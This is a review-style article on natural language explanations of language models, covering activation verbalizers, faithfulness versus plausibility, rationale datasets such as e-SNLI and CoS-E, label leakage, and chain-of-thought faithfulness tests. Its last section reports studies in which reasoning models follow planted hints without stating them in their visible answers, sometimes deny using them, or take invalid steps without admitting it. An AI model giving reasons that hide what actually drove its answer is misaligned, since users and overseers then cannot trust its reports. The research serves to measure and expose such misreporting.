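# Natural language explanations of language models and their internal representations

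## What it means to explain a language model in words

A natural language explanation of a language model is free text meant to describe why the model gave an output or what one of its internal states represents. The model may write the text itself, as a chatbot does when a user asks for its reasons. A second model may also write it after receiving some of the internals of the model under study, which researchers call the target model. Almost anybody can read such text, whereas other ways of explaining a neural network tend to produce scores, colored words or diagrams that take some training to interpret. But an explanation can read well and still be wrong about the model, and readers can't detect the error from the text alone.

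### From the question to the answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then adds one of those tokens to the sequence and starts again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

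The usual picture of this process goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned vector for the token itself. Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads fetch information from the same and earlier token positions; a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Both read the stream and add their result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

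$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Components only add to the stream, so its value at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the components so far have added. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that a component can influence any later component, even one many layers further on. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

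The numbers inside a language model are not labeled with what they represent. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one concept each. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a direction that matches a concept and that, when changed, also changes the model's behavior with respect to that concept.

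In an intervention, a researcher replaces an internal state, or adds a vector to it, and observes whether the output changes. Interventions matter because a model does not necessarily use all the information that its activations contain. An activation can carry what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later component uses. A classifier trained to detect that information will still find it. A negative result is hard to interpret. If a researcher erases the information and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used it, or it may have had a second copy or another way to reach the answer.

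### What the text explains, and what stands behind it

Explaining why a model gave an answer is different from explaining what a vector inside it represents, and doing one can leave the other unexplained. For example, a vector may represent France even if the model produces its answer without using that vector. The explanations can also differ in scope, since a reason for an answer concerns one event, whereas a label for a feature has to hold for every text on which the feature is active.

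Methods of either kind differ in who writes the text, what the writer receives, and what the text has to match.

Either the target model or a second model can write the explanation. In a self-explanation, a model gives a reason for its own answer, before or after answering. The distinction is less clear for explanations of activations. A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation of the target model and writes text about it. It is technically a second model, but Barez and colleagues report that developers typically start it from a copy of the target, and that this usually works better than starting from a different model. This may be because the target already contains much of what is needed to interpret its own activations. But a copy does not seem to be necessary. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes one shared decoder that handles activations from models of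 different families and sizes, with a small trained adapter for each model and layer. On classification, fact retrieval and summarizing the gist of a text, the decoder was competitive with strong systems in which each model explains its own activations.

The material given to the writer of an explanation limits what the explanation can reveal. A second model that sees only the question and the answer has to infer the reasons from behavior, as any informed outsider would. Other methods give the writer a set of example texts on which a neuron or feature is strongly active, or the activation itself. These may carry privileged information, meaning information about the target model that can be obtained from its internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The explanation may still contain none of this information, because a writer given an activation can guess instead of using it.

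The oldest way to judge an explanation is to compare it with a reason that a person wrote for the same answer, or to have a person rate it. A tester can also change the input and check whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. For a feature label, the test can be whether a reader can use the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about an activation, where the right answer is known from the source text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use no prepared answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, pairs a verbalizer, which describes an activation in text, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an estimate of the activation. The closer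 the estimate is to the original activation, the better the text is judged to be.

These standards measure different things, so a text that resembles what a person would have written may still fail every test on the model.

### One answer, explained five ways

Suppose a user asks a model, "What is the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", and the model answers "euro". The table shows five explanations related to this exchange, all made up to show how the methods differ.

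| Form | Invented example | What it explains | Writer and material | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted span | "Eiffel Tower" | The answer | The target model, or a scoring method; the question and the answer | Delete the span and see whether the answer changes |
| Free-text rationale | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France, and France uses the euro." | The answer | The target model; the question and its own answer | Name another landmark and see whether the answer follows |
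| Feature label | "France and French places" | One direction, across all texts | A second model; texts on which the feature is strongly active | Predict the feature's activity on new texts |
| Activation description | "A question about France; the name of a currency comes next." | One vector, at the last token of the question | A verbalizer; the activation | Rebuild the activation from the text |
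| Circuit sketch | "Eiffel Tower" → France; France + "currency" → "euro" | The computation behind the answer | A researcher with tracing software; activations and weights | Replace France with Japan inside the model and see whether the answer becomes "yen" |

The highlighted span and the rationale sentence are both rationales, which are stated reasons for one answer. The span is extractive because it consists of words from the input, and the sentence is free-text because the model composed it. The span leaves the reader to work out why the Eiffel Tower matters. The sentence supplies the missing steps, but this adds several ways the explanation can be wrong. For example, it includes an intermediate step about Paris that may not correspond to anything in the model.

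The feature label doesn't mention currencies, and it would be the same if the user had asked about French cheese, because it describes a direction that happens to be active here. The activation description is more specific to this event, but it doesn't show whether the model used the information about France to reach its answer. It could also contain a confabulation, a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the thing explained. For example, it might state that the user mentioned Paris.

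The circuit sketch is only partly text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for a given behavior. The words in the sketch only name the nodes. Most of the content is in the arrows, and a researcher who draws one is making a prediction about an intervention. The rationale above describes much the same two steps, but a reader can't tell which internal states it refers to, if any.

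### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

The standard terms for judging such explanations come from an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper concerns explanations of decisions. For descriptions of activations, faithfulness has to cover slightly more, including what the model represents as well as what it computes.

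The Eiffel Tower case shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the model never identifies the country, and the word "currency" next to any European landmark is enough to produce "euro". The rationale is then true about the world and easy to believe, but unfaithful. The user has no reason to doubt it until the model also answers "euro" for Tower Bridge in London, where the currency is the pound.

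An explanation can also be faithful but too hard to understand. A complete printout of the model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful, but with 15 tokens, 50 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector, the residual stream alone would contain three million numbers. Hardly anyone would learn from them why the model answered "euro".

Of the two failures, Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it. They also note that training a system to imitate human-written explanations encourages plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

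They therefore advise against asking people to judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They also advise against comparing the explanation with human-written reference answers, which record how a person would reason. If the model had answered "franc", a faithful explanation would have to account for that answer, and a reference text about the euro would be useless.

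What remains are tests on the model, and these rest on assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature, which they collect without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

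Deleting the highlighted span to see whether "euro" disappears relies on the last of these assumptions. The assumption that two models with the same behavior reason in the same way seems doubtful. Barez and colleagues point out that models with identical input–output behavior may run radically different computations, which is a large part of their argument for examining a model's internals. If they are right, agreement in behavior can support an explanation but cannot establish that it is faithful.

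Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than by a yes-or-no standard. An explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. The rationale about France might be faithful for famous landmarks but not for obscure ones, and it would still be useful if the user knew which landmarks it was faithful for.

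Simulatability is how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg credit Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing in 2017, with the test known as forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and have to predict the output without access to the model. Barez and colleagues define a measure of this kind, called explanation utility, as a difference between two probabilities:

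$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the chance that a person who has read the explanation predicts the model's output correctly, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the chance for a person who has not. If readers correctly predict 60 percent of the model's answers to landmark questions unaided and 90 percent after reading an explanation, its utility is 0.3. The questions have to be new because "France uses the euro" reveals the answer to the original question, so predicting that answer correctly would not show that the explanation is useful.

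A text can score well on this measure without being faithful. A note that the model answers "euro" for anything in Europe would greatly help readers predict its answers, even if the note also gave a false account of how the model reaches them internally. The three-million-number printout is faithful but would score about zero.

Predicting a model is also different from using it to do one's own work better. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as a claim about what the model relied on.

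### How surveys have drawn the field

Explanations in words were a small part of the subject in 2020. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues classified 50 papers in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), 46 of which explained individual predictions. In their table, 33 of the papers present the explanation by highlighting, and at most six use natural language. They sort methods by whether the explanation arises as part of the prediction ("self-explaining") or needs a further step afterwards ("post-hoc"). Their "self-explaining" category is broader than self-explanation as used above, because it includes attention weights, which are not text. They deliberately excluded explanations that help a person understand a model's behavior in general, so their classification doesn't cover most current work on features and activations.

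Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, focus on explanations in text. They reviewed 33 articles and trace the literature to 2007, when researchers collected annotators' rationales to make a text classifier more accurate, with explanation as a side benefit. They divide rationales into extractive and "abstractive", or free-text, ones. Their example of an abstractive rationale comes from a multiple-choice question about where a man packing for a long hike put the food. The answer is "backpack", and the rationale is that people use backpacks to carry food and supplies. Gurrapu and colleagues write that reading a rationale reveals the model's decision-making process. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, someone would have to test that claim, because the backpack rationale would be just as sound a reason for the answer if the model had picked "backpack"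 because the word often appears near "hike".

By 2026, Barez and colleagues had given the reading of activations its own chapter, separate from feature extraction, which breaks activations into parts, and circuit discovery, which traces how parts interact. The chapter covers methods that decode or describe what an activation contains. Some of these don't produce sentences, such as older tools that turn an intermediate vector into a list of likely next tokens, and classifiers that test for a single property. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow that a model may use concepts with no natural human description.

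## Models trained on human-written reasons

Researchers originally had to train language models to give reasons. Between about 2016 and 2021, they either made a model select the input words it needed for its answer, or collected human explanations and trained a model to write similar ones. Prompting has since replaced most of this work, but the tests from this period are still useful because they measure several ways a rationale can fail.

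### Selecting words from the input

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks to rate beers from written reviews. The generator reads the whole review and selects which words to keep as the rationale. The encoder reads only those words and predicts the reviewer's star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. If a review gives five stars for appearance, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

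Nobody told the networks which words to keep. They learned together by minimizing a cost, averaged over the generator's possible selections:

$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\|z\|+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ is the true set of ratings, and $z_t$ is 1 if the generator keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes each kept word, and the third penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping, which favors phrases over scattered words. There are too many possible selections to average over, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few at a time. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that this can make training unstable, because the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

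The encoder in this design receives only the rationale, so its prediction can't draw directly on the dropped words. But the generator processes the whole review, so it could in principle infer the rating itself and keep whichever words signal it. The rationale also doesn't show how the encoder uses the words it receives.

Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect that each sentence discusses. For appearance, the generator kept 14 percent of the words, and 96.3 percent of those came from sentences marked as discussing appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for a baseline that used attention weights. For palate, the generator scored 80.2 percent. These numbers measure agreement with people about what is relevant, so they are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

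An explanation that only selects parts of the input can't give a reason the input doesn't state. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but the sentence doesn't state this. For questions like this, researchers turned to free-text rationales and needed examples to train models on.

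### Two collections of explanations

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added explanations to an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Their instructions were to focus on the non-obvious points and to write explanations that make sense without the pair. In one item, the premise is that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

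The collection contains one explanation per training pair and three per validation or test pair. Software flagged 11 percent of the explanations as empty templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and workers rewrote them. In a sample of 1,000, Camburu and colleagues still found an error rate of 9.62 percent overall and 19.55 percent for entailment.

CoS-E, which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, is much smaller. Its first version covers 7,610 training and 950 validation questions with three answer choices each, and a later version covers 9,741 and 1,221 with five choices each. Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, highlighted relevant words in the question, and wrote at least four words on why the answer was the most appropriate. For example, the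 answer to a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

Only one worker explained each question in CoS-E, and the explanations are poor. Narang and colleagues found a question with the answer "cooties" whose explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". They also asked raters whether explanations from CoS-E and e-SNLI supported the answers. A majority of raters said yes for only 16 percent of a sample from CoS-E, compared with 78 percent for e-SNLI.

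The workers in both projects explained why a label is correct, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about imitating human explanations applies to any model trained on these texts.

### Three designs and their training objectives

In the explain-then-predict design, one network learns to write the explanation $e$ from the input $x$ by maximizing $\log P(e\mid x)$, and a separate network learns to choose the answer $y$. In the e-SNLI version, the second network receives only the explanation and maximizes $\log P(y\mid e)$, so its decision depends entirely on that text. This worked because the explanations reveal so much about the label. A network given only the human-written explanations predicted the correct label 96.83 percent of the time. The design does not explain how the first network arrived at its explanation, and that network may have computed an answer before writing anything.

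Rajani and colleagues weakened this connection by also giving the second network the question, so it could answer without using the explanation. The network probably made some use of the explanation, since validation accuracy rose from 63.8 to 72.6 percent.

The predict-then-explain design reverses the order. In the e-SNLI version, the model turns the premise and hypothesis into one vector, from which a classifier picks a label and a decoder writes an explanation. The training loss is a weighted sum, with $\alpha$ set to 0.6:

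$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The classifier and the decoder share a vector, and the decoder receives the predicted label as its first word. Either could connect the explanation to the decision. However, the decoder writes the explanation after the label is predicted, so the explanation can't affect the label, and the decoder can lower its part of the loss by writing something that usually accompanies that label.

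Narang and colleagues put both in one output. They started from T5, a model that turns any text input into a text output, and added the word "explain" to the input. Given a movie review, their model (WT5) learns to produce a string such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". It needs no special architecture and uses the ordinary objective of predicting each token from the previous ones, which splits into two parts:

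$$\log P(y,e\mid x)=\log P(y\mid x)+\log P(e\mid x,y)$$

WT5 also predicts first and explains second, but it uses a single set of parameters for both. The shared parameters and the label already in the output could tie the explanation to the decision, although a large model might learn the two tasks more or less separately. Raters judged 90 percent of the largest WT5 model's explanations to be good on e-SNLI and 30 percent on CoS-E, higher percentages than for the datasets' own explanations. Narang and colleagues describe this as human or super-human performance at explaining. They also concede that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, and their ratings can't rule this out.

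### Correct answers with wrong or contradictory reasons

The e-SNLI experiments had already shown that a model can give a correct label with an incorrect explanation. The predict-then-explain model labeled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but the researchers graded only 34.68 percent of its explanations for those 80 as correct. The explain-then-predict models explained better, with 49.8 percent correct for a simple version and 64.27 percent for one with attention over the input. However, their label accuracy was under 82 percent, compared with about 84 percent for the predict-then-explain model. Part of the gap in explanation scores may arise because the researchers selected among trained predict-then-explain models by their labels alone, and among explain-then-predict models by their explanations.

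Labels are easier than explanations to get right for the wrong reasons. A network that saw only the hypothesis, and so couldn't have done the task properly, still got 66 of 100 labels right, while a similar network trained to write explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. But an explanation marked wrong can still be faithful if the model relied on a bad reason and reported it accurately.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions instead, using the explain-then-predict model with attention. They took an explanation the model had written and produced statements contradicting it, by deleting "not" or switching to a phrasing typical of another label. They trained a second model to take the premise and one of these statements and write a hypothesis likely to elicit that statement.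 They then gave this hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it wrote exactly the contradictory statement.

For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model explained one label with "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis was changed to "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside." A simple search starting from 9,824 test items produced 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct. In a manual check of 100 pairs, 82 percent of the new hypotheses were realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or roughly 4.5 percent of the test items. A manual search by the researchers found no contradictions.

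When two explanations contradict each other, either at least one misreports the model's decision or the model decided badly at least once, and we can't tell which from the pair alone. This model predicts the label only from the explanation, so the false sentence about snowboarding probably did cause the wrong label, which would make it faithful to the last step of the computation.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, began by testing whether a model can answer a question from an explanation alone. On the later version of CoS-E, a model given only the human-written explanation and the answer choices was right 68.63 percent of the time, and adding the question raised this to 80.84 percent. Making the model answer without the question therefore removes information it needs. On e-SNLI, where workers had to write self-contained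 explanations, the difference was about one percentage point.

They then tested T5 models that produce both outputs together, on the assumption that a label and a rationale with a common origin should respond alike to changes in the input:

- **Robustness equivalence.** They added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors for the input words. On the first version of CoS-E, labels and rationales both held up until the noise variance reached about 15, and both had broken down by 20. For the hamburger question, the model went from a sensible answer and reason to "a hamburger is a hamburger".
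- **Feature importance agreement.** They used gradients to find the input words that most affected the label, masked them, retrained the model and measured the quality of its rationales. Quality fell more than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered for the rationale likewise reduced label accuracy.

The models passed both tests on all the datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues call passing them necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, which seems right. Noise strong enough to garble the question would probably spoil both outputs even if the model computed them separately, and two unrelated processes could depend on the same important words.

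### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's output simply by stating it, so simulatability is a less direct test than it appears. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. They estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85 percent of the time in CoS-E and 97 percent in e-SNLI. This is consistent with an earlier result from Rajani and colleagues, whose classifier reached 84.5 percent accuracy without seeing the question when it was given human explanations at test time.

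Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a defect in itself, because a good reason often makes the answer obvious. They want to measure whether the content helps once leakage is held fixed. They use a second T5 model as the simulator, which predicts the first model's output from the input, the explanation or both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The items then fall into a leaking group ($k=1$) and a non-leaking group ($k=0$), and for each group they compute the average gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input:

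$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\mathrm{Acc}_k(\text{input and explanation})-\mathrm{Acc}_k(\text{input}),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.95 where they leak the label, and lower it from 0.65 to 0.60 where they don't. The gains are 0.25 and −0.05, and the adjusted score is their average, 0.10. If 80 percent of the items leak, the raw mean gain is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.19. The raw gain is nearly twice the adjusted score because it gives most of the weight to explanations that leak the label.

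The table gives results from Hase and colleagues, with the adjusted score in percentage points and the simulator's raw accuracy in percent.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: adjusted score | e-SNLI: raw accuracy | CoS-E: adjusted score | CoS-E: raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 | 98.36 | 14.73 | 90.11 |
| Explain, then predict | 0.55 | 93.87 | 3.76 | 82.21 |
| Explain every possible answer, then predict | 6.74 | 99.84 | 10.32 | 88.53 |
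| One model for both, explanation written without the answer | −15.83 | 93.72 | −7.07 | 81.05 |
| One model for both, explanation written from the answer | 4.34 | 99.97 | −1.31 | 92.31 |

The bottom row is the design closest to WT5. On CoS-E it has the highest raw accuracy in the table, but its adjusted score is slightly negative, so its explanations appear to have helped mainly by giving away the answer. The design that explains every possible answer had the highest adjusted score of the four model designs on both datasets. It scored above the human explanations on e-SNLI and below them on CoS-E, though the confidence intervals are wide (6.74 ± 4.53 on e-SNLI).

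One weakness of the score is that it counts both groups equally, so when 97 percent of explanations leak, half the score depends on the remaining 3 percent. Another is that the simulator is only a rough substitute for a person. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 items, their judgments of leakage correlated with the simulator's at 0.53, and their item-level scores at only 0.29.

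Crowdworkers who rated the same kinds of explanation tended to prefer those that leaked the answer. The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone, while the adjusted score did not correlate well with ratings. The preference was small. For e-SNLI, leaking explanations scored 3.21 on a five-point scale, against 3.02 for the others. Still, it is a reason for caution about any claim that rests on ratings, including those for WT5.

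### From writing reasons to judging them

Prompting removed most of the need for training sets of explanations. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 with 8 to 24 examples, each containing a question, its correct answer and an explanation, then asked it to explain a new item. When the examples came from the datasets, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation in 44.8 percent of comparisons on CoS-E and the crowdworker's in 20.3 percent. On e-SNLI, they preferred the crowdworker's in 63.6 percent and GPT-3's in 24.8 percent.

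The gap narrowed when the researchers wrote better explanations for the prompt themselves. GPT-3 then won by 78.9 to 7.2 percent on CoS-E and lost by 40.7 to 49.6 percent on e-SNLI. It came close to a tie on ECQA, a later collection made to fix the quality problems of CoS-E. Those problems make the CoS-E win less impressive, but about a hundred carefully written examples had come close to matching much larger crowdsourcing projects.

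GPT-3 was given the correct answer in every case, because raters tended to give lower ratings to explanations of answers they disagreed with. The comparison therefore measures how well GPT-3 can justify a given answer, not whether it can report the reasons for its own answers.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also proposed that crowdworkers judge explanations instead of writing them. All three raters accepted GPT-3's first explanation for 46.3 percent of questions from CommonsenseQA, the dataset CoS-E is built on. When GPT-3 generated four more explanations per question, all three raters accepted at least one of the five for 79.5 percent of questions. The researchers used such judgments to train a filter that picks out acceptable explanations.

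Recent work has mostly continued in this direction. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) still fine-tunes models to produce a rationale followed by an answer, but either a person or a model may write the rationale for each training item. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), people trained in language processing score and compare rationales, on the grounds that anonymous crowdworkers can't do this well. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes human explanations as slow and expensive to collect, and its prompt examples use explanations from people, the model itself, and other models.

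Researchers also continue to develop models that extract rationales without training on human ones. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) use a single model to classify a text and score each token's relevance, which avoids the instability of training separate networks against each other. They report that the model's rationales agree better with human annotations than those of earlier methods.

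In some fields, such as medicine, researchers still train models on reasons from human experts. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) found that this did not consistently improve classification performance. Models trained on the rationales together with the full reports highlighted passages more like those the experts had chosen, but training on the rationales alone was not enough. The study counts this overlap as explainability, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is plausibility.

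## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

Users of current language models can get reasons by asking for them. A model may explain its answer afterwards, or it may first write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps leading to the answer. Both kinds of text are self-explanations. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, put these in a separate "thinking" channel before the answer.

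### Why the reasons may not match the computation

Next-token training teaches a model to continue text the way people do, and the explanations in that text are mostly people's explanations of people's decisions. The training objective never compares an explanation with the activations behind the model's answer, so it rewards an accurate report no more than a sentence that often appears in that context. A model asked how it added 36 and 59 may describe carrying the one, the method taught in school, whatever it computed internally. Further training on human ratings has the same problem, because the raters can't see the computation either.

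A model's stated reasons could still be accurate. While the model explains its answer, its attention heads can retrieve information from the activations it computed for the question, so the explanation can contain privileged information. Ordinary training doesn't require models to report this information, but some researchers now train them specifically to do so.

A chain of thought has a further connection to the answer, because the model reads back every token it has written. For a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $y$, the probability splits into two factors:

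$$P(r,y\mid x)=P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

The second factor depends on $r$, so the reasoning can help determine the answer. If the model has written that 24 percent of 30 percent is 7.2 percent, it can copy that result into its answer. But the factor also depends on $x$, and the model may be able to answer from the question alone. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't make it a cause of the answer.

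*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. It has causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the text of the explanation. A reason given after the answer can only have explanatory faithfulness.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Researchers rarely know why a model gave an answer, but they can introduce a cause and test whether the model reports it. They ask a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer, keep the cases where the cue changed the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this test well known. In the version that Lanham and colleagues describe, the cue was in the sample questions that preceded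 the real one. For instance, the correct option might be (A) in every sample question. The models' answers followed the cue, but their reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention it.

If a planted cue influenced the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. An explanation that does mention the cue may still leave out other influences, which this test doesn't check for.

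Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a chain of thought fails to mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) argues for the position in its title. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right for some cases. A hint toward option B might lead a model to work out an argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. The chain of thought would describe the last steps accurately but omit the hint that prompted them. That could be good enough for someone checking the arithmetic, but not for someone checking whether users can sway the model.

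Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which such models sometimes denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used, which is worse than not mentioning it.

More recent figures come from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

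| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking channel | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

The thinking text acknowledged the hint in nearly 88 percent of cases and the visible answer in about a third, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. The gap between the two varied a lot, exceeding 90 percent for some combinations of model and hint type. A text can also acknowledge a hint without saying that the hint decided the answer, so 88 percent is probably a generous estimate of faithfulness.

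Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", in which a model takes a clearly invalid step without admitting it. To test whether the models could recognize these steps, the researchers had each model grade its own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, flagged all 13 questions on which a person had confirmed such an error, while Qwen 72B flagged 3 of 10. The paper concludes that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, which weakens the evidence that it recognized the errors in the 13.

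Cue tests also yield fewer cases to examine as models improve, because fewer cues mislead them and they make fewer reasoning errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

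### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A researcher can also alter a model's chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, typically about four sentences long, and altered them in four ways.

- **Early answering.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, including before the first, and asked for an answer at each point. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
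- **Adding mistakes.** A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. With the 24 changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent instead of 7.2 and chose a different option.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, to check whether the benefit came from the extra computation that additional tokens allow.
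- **Paraphrasing.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the reasoning, to check whether the original wording carried hidden information.

The table shows some of the results. For early answering and added mistakes, the score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened, so a higher score means the model relied more on the text.

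| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (civil service logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

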